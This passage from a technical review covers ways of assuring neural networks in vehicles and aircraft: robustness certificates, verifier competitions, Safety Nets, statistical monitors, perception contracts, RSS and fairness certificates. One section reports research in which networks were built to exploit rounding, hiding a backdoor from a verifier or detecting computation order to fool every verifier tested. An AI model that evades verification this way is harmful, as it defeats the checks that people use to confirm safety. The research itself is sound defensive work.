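The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. This lowers the probability of "pedestrian" the most when the pictures classified as "pedestrian" all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

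Because the exact value of p is unknown, the system estimates a lower limit from the noisy copies using the exact binomial method. The certificate therefore has a confidence parameter, δ, which concerns the sampled noise. The draws are independent because the system generates this noise itself. With 100,000 copies and δ = 0.001, the lower limit on p is 0.99993 if all copies agree, which gives the largest possible radius, about 3.8σ. Certifying ten pictures a second this way would take a million network evaluations per second.

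Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had reached 71% at the same radius by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification.

However, a radius of 0.5 is small for a picture with 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, which has 150,528 values. If all of them change by the same amount, each can change by only 0.5/√150,528 = 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level. Allowing every value to change by eight levels would require a radius of 12.2, and therefore a σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the difference between black and white. Noise that strong would hide almost all of the picture.

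Using a different kind of noise doesn't solve this problem. In 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that, to guarantee robustness to a fixed change in every pixel value for any underlying classifier, the noise in nearly every pixel has to grow with the square root of the number of values. This guarantee is therefore harder to obtain for higher-resolution images.

### From pixel distances to fog and odd vehicles

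Even light fog changes pictures by more than these regions allow. In a common model of fog, each pixel's new brightness is t times its old brightness plus 1 − t times the fog's brightness. If t = 0.9 and the fog has a brightness of 200, a dark coat with a brightness of 50 changes to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 65. This change of 15 levels is nearly twice the limit for the network that already errs on 43% of unaltered pictures. Most of the region that the verifier must cover consists of speckled patterns that no weather produces.

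A more natural region would contain only foggy versions of a picture. Engineers could add the fog formula to the network as an extra first layer, with t as its only input, and seek a proof for every t between 0.7 and 1. The proof would cover that model of fog in that scene, but real fog also hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters light from headlamps.

The competition benchmark MetaRoom applies a similar idea to camera movement in indoor scenes. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. However, the properties cover only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

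Another approach uses a second network to generate the pictures. In one benchmark, a generator draws the view of a vehicle ahead, given its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. With only five inputs, a small region of input values can produce pictures that differ in realistic ways. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A successful proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so someone still has to show that a real camera would produce similar ones.

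Odd vehicles, such as a trailer carrying half a house, are harder to verify because no formula turns a picture of an ordinary lorry into pictures of every strange load that might appear on a road. Engineers therefore can't give the verifier a region to check. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem, because a new type of aircraft is still described by the same distances, angles and speeds.

### How a proof can fail in the running system

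Verifiers usually model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. The order of operations can differ between processors, so the same weights can give different outputs on different machines.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors in a network's arithmetic can invalidate proofs. They adjusted the brightness of pictures until a complete verifier could only just prove that the network's answers were stable. They then found pictures near the edge of the proved region that the actual implementation classified differently. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor in a network that a verifier certified as robust.

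A verifier can round its own calculations outwards so that its limits always contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed that the network's output on a particular chip may still lie outside those limits. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour in response, and fooled every verifier they tested. These networks were malicious, and an ordinary network is less likely to produce outputs outside its limits. A proof with a wide margin also gives some protection, provided that engineers can show that rounding errors on the actual chip stay within the margin.

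The competition's organisers have the same difficulty deciding who is right. Ladner and colleagues now accept a counterexample as a refutation only if it satisfies the property's exact conditions when a fixed version of standard software runs the network. They acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases, because the standard software rounds too.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer in 2026. One early-stage tool gave 955 such answers, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. α,β-CROWN gave one, in a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from standard searches.

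These counts can miss false proofs, because the organisers generally know that a proof is wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox samples the region and can declare a property true without proving it, according to its own description. It declared 204 properties true but received only two penalties in the whole track. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best reported 123. That may be a real advance, but the designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether the proofs are sound.

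One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. Another remedy is to verify the verifier itself, as *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does for one component of the VeRAPAk tool.

### Safety Nets: storing every mistake

If engineers know the right answer for every possible input, they can check the network's output for each one instead of using these proofs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. HCAS advises turning left or right, and VCAS advises climbing or descending.

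Both systems start from tables that list the best advice for each combination of positions, speeds and other conditions. The tables for the full ACAS X family are too big for current aircraft computers. They need at least 4 GiB of memory even after heavy reduction, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A small neural network can imitate such a table, but it will get some entries wrong. A *Safety Net* corrects them as follows:

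1. Engineers train the network on the whole table. There is no separate test set, because the network only has to reproduce known answers and never has to generalise.
2. They run the network on every entry and store each one it gets wrong in a lookup table, along with the right advice.
3. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry and checks the lookup table. If the entry is there, it returns the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network.

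The combined system therefore gives the right advice for every entry, however good or bad the network is. A worse network only makes the lookup table larger. To find a good balance, Christensen and colleagues varied the number and width of the layers, the type of unit and the form of the output, training each combination five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and ReLU did better than two newer alternatives. The final systems had the following sizes:

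| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The lookup tables hold about 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. On an ordinary processor, each answer takes less than 0.05 milliseconds to compute, and the aircraft needs one per second.

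The totals are about 860 and 18 times smaller than 4 GiB, but the 4 GiB is for a much larger problem. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the full system must handle speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range at a similar level of detail would take about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the horizontal system, instead of 53,792. They say their sizes are not representative of a production system.

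On the reduced problem, a plain table might be smaller than a Safety Net. At one byte of advice per point, the HCAS grid's roughly 2.2 million points would take about 2.1 MiB and the VCAS grid's roughly 36.5 million about 34.8 MiB, each less than the corresponding Safety Net. The VCAS lookup table is unusually wasteful, at about 280 bytes per correction. By the study's estimate, a compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain table. For HCAS, however, the networks alone are larger than the plain table. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct every error in the table, but not yet that it saves much memory.

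The zero-error claim also holds only at the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. An intruder at 4 degrees would get the advice for 0 degrees, which may not be the best advice for 4. The original systems instead blended the scores of neighbouring entries. An earlier Safety Net, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues described in 2021, divided a smaller version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network throughout each one. Boxes without a proof went into the lookup table. This covered the space between the grid points, which Christensen and colleagues leave to future work.

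Rounding can also cause the aircraft's computer to calculate slightly different scores from the workstation that checked the entries, so the network could make mistakes that are not in the lookup table. Engineers would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's hardware or show that the two computers' outputs match.

Above all, a Safety Net needs a complete table of right answers. The makers of ACAS X computed theirs from a mathematical model of how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be. A pedestrian detector can't have such a table, because even at 30 by 30 pixels there are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures, far too many to list. Developers use learning for perception because they can't write down the right answer for every picture.

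### A statistical remedy

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems with learned components need. Exact verifiers don't scale to the largest networks, while faster methods give only partial guarantees. Testing finds faults but doesn't prove their absence. An assessor can argue that some conventional programs may contain no faults, but can't argue this for neural networks because their failures are too easy to find. Analysis before deployment also can't cover everything in an open environment.

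This argument's 2023 estimate that approximate verifiers could handle at most about 10,000 hidden units is out of date, because the proofs for VGG-16 now go far beyond that, at least for some regions. The problem of the open environment remains, because even with a faster verifier, someone still has to define the region and the right answer.

One approach combines analysis of the whole system with analysis of the learned component. Engineers write system-level requirements, such as "if a pedestrian is ahead, the car brakes before reaching them", in a formal language that can express the order of events. They also test the system in simulation. Each requirement gets a statistical guarantee, with an error limit ε and a confidence parameter δ, instead of an absolute one.

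This requires similar guarantees for the components. An overall error rate for the detector is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the car, but if the two tend to occur together, the analysis needs an error bound for each image.

At the component level, a *runtime monitor* checks every input to the network. During development, the monitor records the network's internal activity on known examples, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. A box is positive if the network behaved well on the cases inside it and negative if it did not. In service, the system accepts the network's answer if the activity falls in a positive box and rejects the answer if the activity falls in a negative one.

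Two limits then apply. The first is on the error rate within each box, calculated from the examples inside it. For instance, if a positive box contains 1,000 independent new examples and no mistakes, the zero-failure rule gives a limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence. For the limits on 100 such boxes to all hold at once with the same confidence, each must rise to about 0.8%. The second limit is on how often the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs in the confirmed boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these limits into one guarantee to future work.

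Like a group-wise guarantee, the proposal could reveal a high error rate at dusk. A monitor can also increase safety by rejecting more answers, but this makes the system less useful.

But the limits again come from samples, so they have the same weaknesses as test-set bounds. An unusual vehicle could also produce internal activity similar to an ordinary car's and land in a positive box. The limit would account for this only to the extent that such vehicles appeared in the sample. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never happen, but they consider such a proof infeasible in practice.

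## Proofs and calculations for the whole vehicle

Whether a detector's mistake causes a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle, including its other sensors, its brakes and any human watching. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that analysing a learned model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical aircraft. Engineers can start from a safety target for the vehicle and calculate how many errors the model may make. They can also assume a limit on the model's errors and prove that the vehicle then stays safe.

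### From a safety target to an error limit

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the target. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Engineers classify the hazard. A missing warning is "minor", because pilots look out for the signs themselves. The guidance that Pai uses allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.
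2. They divide this allowance among the parts of the system using a *fault tree*, a diagram of how failures of the parts can cause the hazard. The learned component's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves it because an aircraft meets an average of two signs per flight, which leaves a limit of one missed sign in 5,000.
3. They choose a voting rule. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.
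4. They find the highest miss rate per image, p, that still meets the limit.

If the network misses the sign in each image independently, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(12 − j), summed over j from 7 to 12

This equals one in 5,000 when p is 0.124. The network's true error on images that contain a sign may therefore be as high as 12.4%.

Pai sets a stricter limit of 10% for the test, which leaves a margin of 2.4 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the team needs 26,393 independent images to have at most a 0.1% chance that the measured rate is off by more than half the margin.

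The pilot and the vote make such a high error rate tolerable. Without a pilot watching for signs, a missing warning could be much worse than minor, so the target would be stricter. The vote reduces a 12.4% error rate per image to 0.02% per sign. If the target were 200,000 times stricter, at one missed sign in a billion, the formula would still allow an error rate of 2% per image, about a sixth of the current limit.

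The result is possible only because the formula treats the 12 images as independent. The system has to work from 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the images. Over such a short time, glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the rest.

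Suppose glare hides the sign completely on one approach in 1,000. This adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the average miss rate, so the network can still meet the 10% limit. But the system now misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements. Engineers must then verify the system with realistic, correlated images. Pai also argues that the requirements describe the worst tolerable case, because random errors lie between perfect performance and constant failure. The glare example contradicts this, because the network meets its per-image limit but the system still misses its target. The team must therefore also test whole approaches. By the zero-failure rule, about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would show with 95% confidence that the system meets its target. Such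 a test may be feasible for a minor hazard, but not for a catastrophic one.

The calculation also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in the scene looks like a "No Entry" sign. Pai leaves false detections to future work and says that omitting them makes the current requirements too optimistic.

### How errors add up over time

A pedestrian detector that misses 1% of frames shows how much it matters whether misses are independent. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and a pedestrian stays in view. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n frames is 1 − 0.99^n, which is nearly 10% after one second and almost 100% after a minute. A planner that needed the pedestrian's position in every frame would soon fail. But with the same independence, the chance of missing any given five frames in a row is only 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

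Now suppose that after a miss, the chance of missing the pedestrian in the next frame is 90%, perhaps because the pedestrian is standing in shadow. To keep the average miss rate at 1%, only about one in 1,000 successful detections can be followed by a miss. Misses then come in runs averaging ten frames.

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 1% | 1% |
| At least one miss in a second | 9.6% | 1.9% |
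| At least one miss in a minute | 99.8% | 46% |
| Runs of five or more misses per hour | 0.0000036 | 24 |

Correlation makes isolated misses rarer but half-second gaps more than six million times as frequent. In the extreme case, the detector detects 99 of 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the other one. A bound on the average error is the same for all these detectors, so a team has to label whole sequences and measure how long the misses last to tell them apart.

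### Failure rates for visual landing

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the FAA. One neural network finds the runway in a camera image. A second estimates the runway's geometry, and conventional software uses that estimate to calculate the aircraft's position.

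The tracker, which is also conventional software, locks onto a runway after several consecutive detections. When the network misses the runway, the tracker extrapolates its position, and it drops the lock after a set number of consecutive misses. For a network that misses the runway in 10% of frames, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that the chance of losing the lock at least once in five minutes is 1.6% if the tracker drops it after five consecutive misses, and 1.6 in ten million if it drops it after ten. At six frames a second, the five extra frames take less than a second.

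They assumed for simplicity that frames are independent, but said that a complete assessment would include correlations. In their measurements, the second network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. If the first network's misses persisted for as long, the two-state model from the pedestrian example would predict about seven interruptions in five minutes, even with the ten-miss rule.

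For position errors, the system uses a *Kalman filter*, which combines each new estimate with a prediction from the aircraft's recent movement and gives more weight to the less uncertain of the two. Filtering greatly reduces independent errors because they partly cancel out, but it does much less to reduce an error that stays in the same direction for three seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the filter by adding simulated network errors to two simulated approaches. The filter removed most of the noise, but the simulated errors were again independent.

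The team also assumed that those errors followed a bell curve, and it calculated the guarantees as if it had a million test images. Collecting and labeling that many would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view and about six weeks' work for 20 annotators. The team excluded one runway where the errors were clearly biased.

Flight tests in Florida in March 2021 produced failures that these calculations don't cover. The system lost track of the runway when the aircraft manoeuvred sharply and the experimental computer processed too few frames. A wrong runway size in the database caused errors in height and distance. On some approaches the system locked onto something other than the runway. The calculation for false detections shows that they will rarely line up into a track if they are randomly scattered, but most false detections in flight were systematic, and the team attributed them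 mainly to a lack of data.

The permitted failure rate also depends on whether a pilot is in charge. The study classifies wrong guidance given without warning as "major" when a pilot is in charge and "catastrophic" when the aircraft lands itself. On the FAA's scale for large aeroplanes, the permitted rate for the same network is therefore 10,000 times lower when the aircraft lands itself.

After a 2020 project on visual landing, EASA and Daedalean worked on a second project, on detecting other aircraft. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain when errors persist from one frame to the next. A tiny change in the next image may correct an error caused by a quirk in the current one, but the network will probably fail again if the scene is difficult or the training data contained few like it. They recommend checking the average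 error separately in different parts of the operating conditions. The public version omits their tracking analysis and fault trees as confidential, so outsiders can't check how the project turned errors per frame into failure rates.

### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* deals with correlation by limiting the size of every error. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues developed the method for vehicles with learned perception and a conventional controller. As Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they assume the vehicle is safe with perfect perception, then prove that it stays safe if perception errors remain within a certain range.

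For example, suppose a car stays in its lane as long as its offset from the centre, y, is at most 0.8 metres. Perception reports y + e, where e is the error. At each step, the controller corrects a fifth of the reported offset, while wind and bumps push the car sideways by up to 0.05 metres:

new offset = y − 0.2·(y + e) + push = 0.8·y − 0.2·e + push

If the error is never larger than b, a car within 0.8 metres of the centre has a new offset of at most 0.64 + 0.2·b + 0.05 metres. This is no more than 0.8 metres if b is at most 0.55 metres. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car never leaves its lane. The proof covers every sequence of errors within the limit, including one in which they all push the car the same way.

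A contract can also allow larger errors where they do less harm. When the car is exactly in the centre, even an error of 3.75 metres can't take it out of the lane in one step.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes the method's two conditions. The contract must include every output the real perception module would produce, at least in some part of the environment. The vehicle must also stay within a set of safe states when the contract replaces the module in the analysis. Mitra's group built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the approach to landing, whereas earlier work mostly concerned a single vehicle following a lane. The landing analysis can reveal conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as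 a low sun.

The researchers prove only the second condition mathematically. The perception software is too complex for a proof, so they check the first condition against recorded inputs and outputs. Mitra describes the result as a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a network stays within the required limits. The complete argument therefore depends on both a theorem about the controller and a sample of the network's errors.

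A limit that holds for 99% of frames would be a weak basis for the theorem. At ten frames a second, the network would exceed the limit once every ten seconds on average. The car might still be safe, particularly near the centre of its lane, but the proof would no longer apply. A conformal margin for a whole trajectory fits the theorem better, because it bounds the chance that the network exceeds the limit at any point.

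*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) presents a method that learns to turn each perception output into a set that contains the true value with high probability. The controller then takes the whole set into account. In experiments, a quadcopter landed safely on a pad with this method but failed without it, which demonstrates a practical benefit but does not establish a failure rate. Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the group's guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing had seen better runway alignment in simulation.

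### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Even with perfect perception, a car can collide because it drives too close to another. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, addresses this with a model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). RSS defines safe distances and a "proper response" for a car that is closer than that.

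For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance comes from a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, ρ, and then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate. The rear car stops without a collision if the gap is at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is the braking the rear car is guaranteed to apply, and b_max is the front car's hardest braking. If d is negative, the required gap is zero.

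Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

The proof proceeds step by step through time. While the gap is safe, the rear car can drive freely. When the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response avoids a collision as long as the front car brakes no harder than its limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the safe-distance rules in a formal model for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. In the second case, both cars share the responsibility to brake.

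If every vehicle follows the RSS rules and the assumptions hold, the collisions RSS covers can't happen. If only one vehicle follows them, it can still be in a collision but is not to blame under the rules. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the goal as not causing accidents, rather than never being in one. A car waiting at a red light can't prevent a lorry from hitting it from behind, and Mobileye's researchers argue that no driving policy could guarantee complete safety in such traffic. That is a reasonable limit for a theorem, but the EU's indicative target counts deaths per hour, so a manufacturer also has to consider collisions its car isn't to blame for.

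*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) treats RSS as a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check, and discusses what full safety proofs still require. One difficulty is setting the braking limits, which vary with the road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 metres per second squared, which raises the safe distance in the example from 40.4 to 46.6 metres. In 2019, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast showed that slopes, bends and changing road surfaces complicate the guarantee, particularly when conditions change while a car is braking. Assuming the worst for every parameter would require gaps so large that other drivers would constantly move into them. A car can instead adjust the parameters to the conditions, but it then has to recognise ice or a slope correctly.

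The larger assumption is that the car's perception is accurate. If the car overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, it calculates a distance that is 4.75 metres too short. If it also overestimates the gap by up to 2 metres, it needs to keep a measured distance of 47.1 metres instead of 40.4. Engineers could therefore calculate the extra margin from a limit on perception error, such as the one in a perception contract. But no margin helps if the detector misses the front car altogether.

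Mobileye proposes combining several sensing systems. If their failures are nearly independent, developers can test each system to a much weaker standard than the combination has to meet. But Butler and Finelli found that no feasible test can establish this kind of independence at very low failure rates.

### Safety filters and backup controllers

A *safety filter* enforces a rule while the vehicle is moving. It consists of a monitor, a backup controller and a switch between the backup and the main controller, which may be a neural network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) notes that formal verification usually takes place before deployment. A filter instead acts on the situation the vehicle is in.

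The guarantee requires a set S of states from which the backup controller can always keep the vehicle safe. The filter allows the main controller's action only if every state the action could lead to is in S, and otherwise the backup takes over. A vehicle that starts in S therefore never leaves it, however badly the neural network performs. For the following car, S could include every gap of at least the RSS distance, with braking as the backup.

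This proof requires no limit on the network's error rate, but it assumes that the filter has the vehicle's correct state, predicts every possible next state and switches to the backup in time. The backup also has to work from every state in S.

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (Cima et al., 2020) demonstrates the architecture on a taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to find the runway centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS and inertial sensors show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees with the network. The monitor can also react to unfamiliar images, but the designers do not rely on that check for safety.

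Cima and colleagues doubt that the approach works as a general substitute for assurance of the network itself. Stopping may be dangerous on a motorway or a runway. Recognising danger can be as hard as the original task. For example, a monitor that checks whether the network has missed another aircraft must detect aircraft itself. Switching between controllers can introduce new failures, and even a perfect monitor doesn't make the main system perform its task correctly.

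Daedalean, which co-wrote that report, develops learned avionics and has a commercial interest in assuring the network directly. Its objections are still sound for perception, but they are weaker for tasks like taxiing, where separate sensors can check the aircraft's position and stopping is often safe.

How much a monitor helps depends on whether it tends to fail at the same time as the network. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous mistake gets through once in a million hours. If 10% of the network's mistakes have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as glare in a shared camera, one gets through about every 10,000 hours.

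## Fairness certificates

A fairness certificate bounds how much a model's errors or decisions can differ from one group or person to another. A bound on the model's average error doesn't show whether the model works equally well for everyone.

### Group and individual fairness

*Group fairness* compares rates between groups. If the detector misses a child with probability m_c and an adult with probability m_a, it is fair within a tolerance ε when

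|m_c − m_a| ≤ ε

The fairness criterion *demographic parity* compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, such as a loan. *Equal opportunity* compares this only among people who qualify, and *equalised odds* also compares it among people who don't. Some criteria use a ratio instead of a difference. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a US hiring guideline that minority candidates should get job offers at no less than 80% of the majority's rate.

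*Individual fairness* requires similar people to get similar outputs. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, use a strict version:

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x, s₁ and s₂

Here s is a sensitive feature, such as sex, and x is the rest of the model's input about the person. This setup suits models that take form entries as input. A pedestrian detector takes only pixels, with no "age" entry to change from adult to child, so group fairness is more useful for cars.

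### Testing for a gap on held-out data

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made a fairness test part of the training algorithm. The user defines a quantity g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, such as |m_c − m_a| − ε. The algorithm a, given random data D, must then satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Their algorithms work as follows:

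1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a model that is accurate and likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on g. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues used data on 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. According to the project's website, UMass' *AI Safety*, the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions were designed to keep this gap within 0.05 points with about 95% confidence, and their measured gaps were within that limit. The confidence level is approximate because these versions use statistical approximations. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines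 Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) explains that strict methods such as Hoeffding's inequality can require impractical amounts of data.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee by never returning a model, because returning none counts as fair. Methods can also fail to return a model in practice, which limits their usefulness. In experiments for *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), a Seldonian method called Shifty found no solution in up to five of ten runs at some settings. A team that changes its model after such a result needs fresh test data, as with any test-set bound.

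*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) extends the approach to a processed version of the data, so that the limit covers every model later trained on it. The proof assumes an ideal adversary that finds the largest possible disparity, but the experiments use a trained model, which might not find it.

A valid certificate has to show that the gap between groups is small, and failing to detect a gap does not show this. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if the confidence intervals for its group disparities contain zero. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which are more likely to contain zero, so under this rule a team could make its model easier to certify by collecting less data.

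### How many children a test needs

Suppose a team wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that its detector's miss rates for children and adults differ by at most two percentage points. It tests the detector on n independent images of children and n of adults. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured gap is too low by t or more is at most exp(−n·t²). For t = 0.02, this bound is 5% when n is about 7,500. But if the measured gap is one point, only one point remains for sampling error, so t is 0.01 and the team needs about 30,000 images of each group.

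Exact binomial limits require fewer images when misses are rare. The team calculates a 95% interval for each group's miss rate and checks that every value in one interval is within two percentage points of every value in the other.

| Measured miss rates | Images of each group, Hoeffding | Images of each group, exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 7,500 | 1,900 |
| 5% and 6% | 30,000 | 8,200 |
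| 20% and 20% | 7,500 | 6,200 |
| 20% and 21% | 30,000 | 25,000 |

The rows with equal rates give minimum sample sizes, because chance alone will usually produce some measured gap between the groups. A team that expects miss rates of about 5% in both groups should therefore plan for about 8,200 children and 8,200 adults.

Extra images of adults can't make up for missing images of children. Even with unlimited images of adults and no measured gap, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3,700 images of children. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore uses the size of the smaller group to measure how much data an audit needs. The team can search specifically for images of children, as long as these are independent and representative of the children the car will encounter.

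### Measured gaps in pedestrian detection

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four data sets. It counted a pedestrian as missed if no detected box overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The table gives miss rates for three of the detectors and the average for all eight.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
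|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Children had a significantly higher miss rate in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. The gap was large even for the most accurate detectors. Martim Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found clearly worse detection of children in detectors that mostly used older techniques, so the gap has appeared in two generations of detectors.

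Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look smaller in the images. They show that undetected pedestrians tend to appear small, but this doesn't establish how much of the gap in detection between children and adults is due to size. Knowing that would help in fixing the problem, although a child in the road is in the same danger whatever the cause. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) extends the study of unequal detection to pedestrians' poses and to pedestrians who are partly hidden.

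The evidence on skin tone is mixed. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson and colleagues found that detectors did worse on people with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor hidden body parts explained the difference. Li and colleagues used images from the same driving collection, BDD100K, and found almost no average gap, though three of their detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. The two studies used different detectors and measures of performance, so the later one doesn't directly refute the earlier one.

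It doesn't show that the detectors are fair, either. PRNet's measured skin-tone gap was only 0.2 points, but there were just 789 labels for people with dark skin and 2,724 for those with light skin. Even if the labels were all independent, Hoeffding's inequality would only limit the gap to about 5.2 points. The same calculation puts Cascade RCNN's age gap at 16 points or more. The data are therefore enough to establish a large age gap but not to certify that the skin-tone gap is small.

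The average miss rates for men and women were almost identical by day, but at night they were 33.2% for men and 36.6% for women. For children at night, the average was 63%, based on only about 70 children. The whole study included 591 children, so a team collecting similar images would need about 115,000 images to find 8,200 children. These figures are for publicly available detectors working on single images, and cars with several sensors and tracking may have very different gaps.

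### Proofs over a population model or every input

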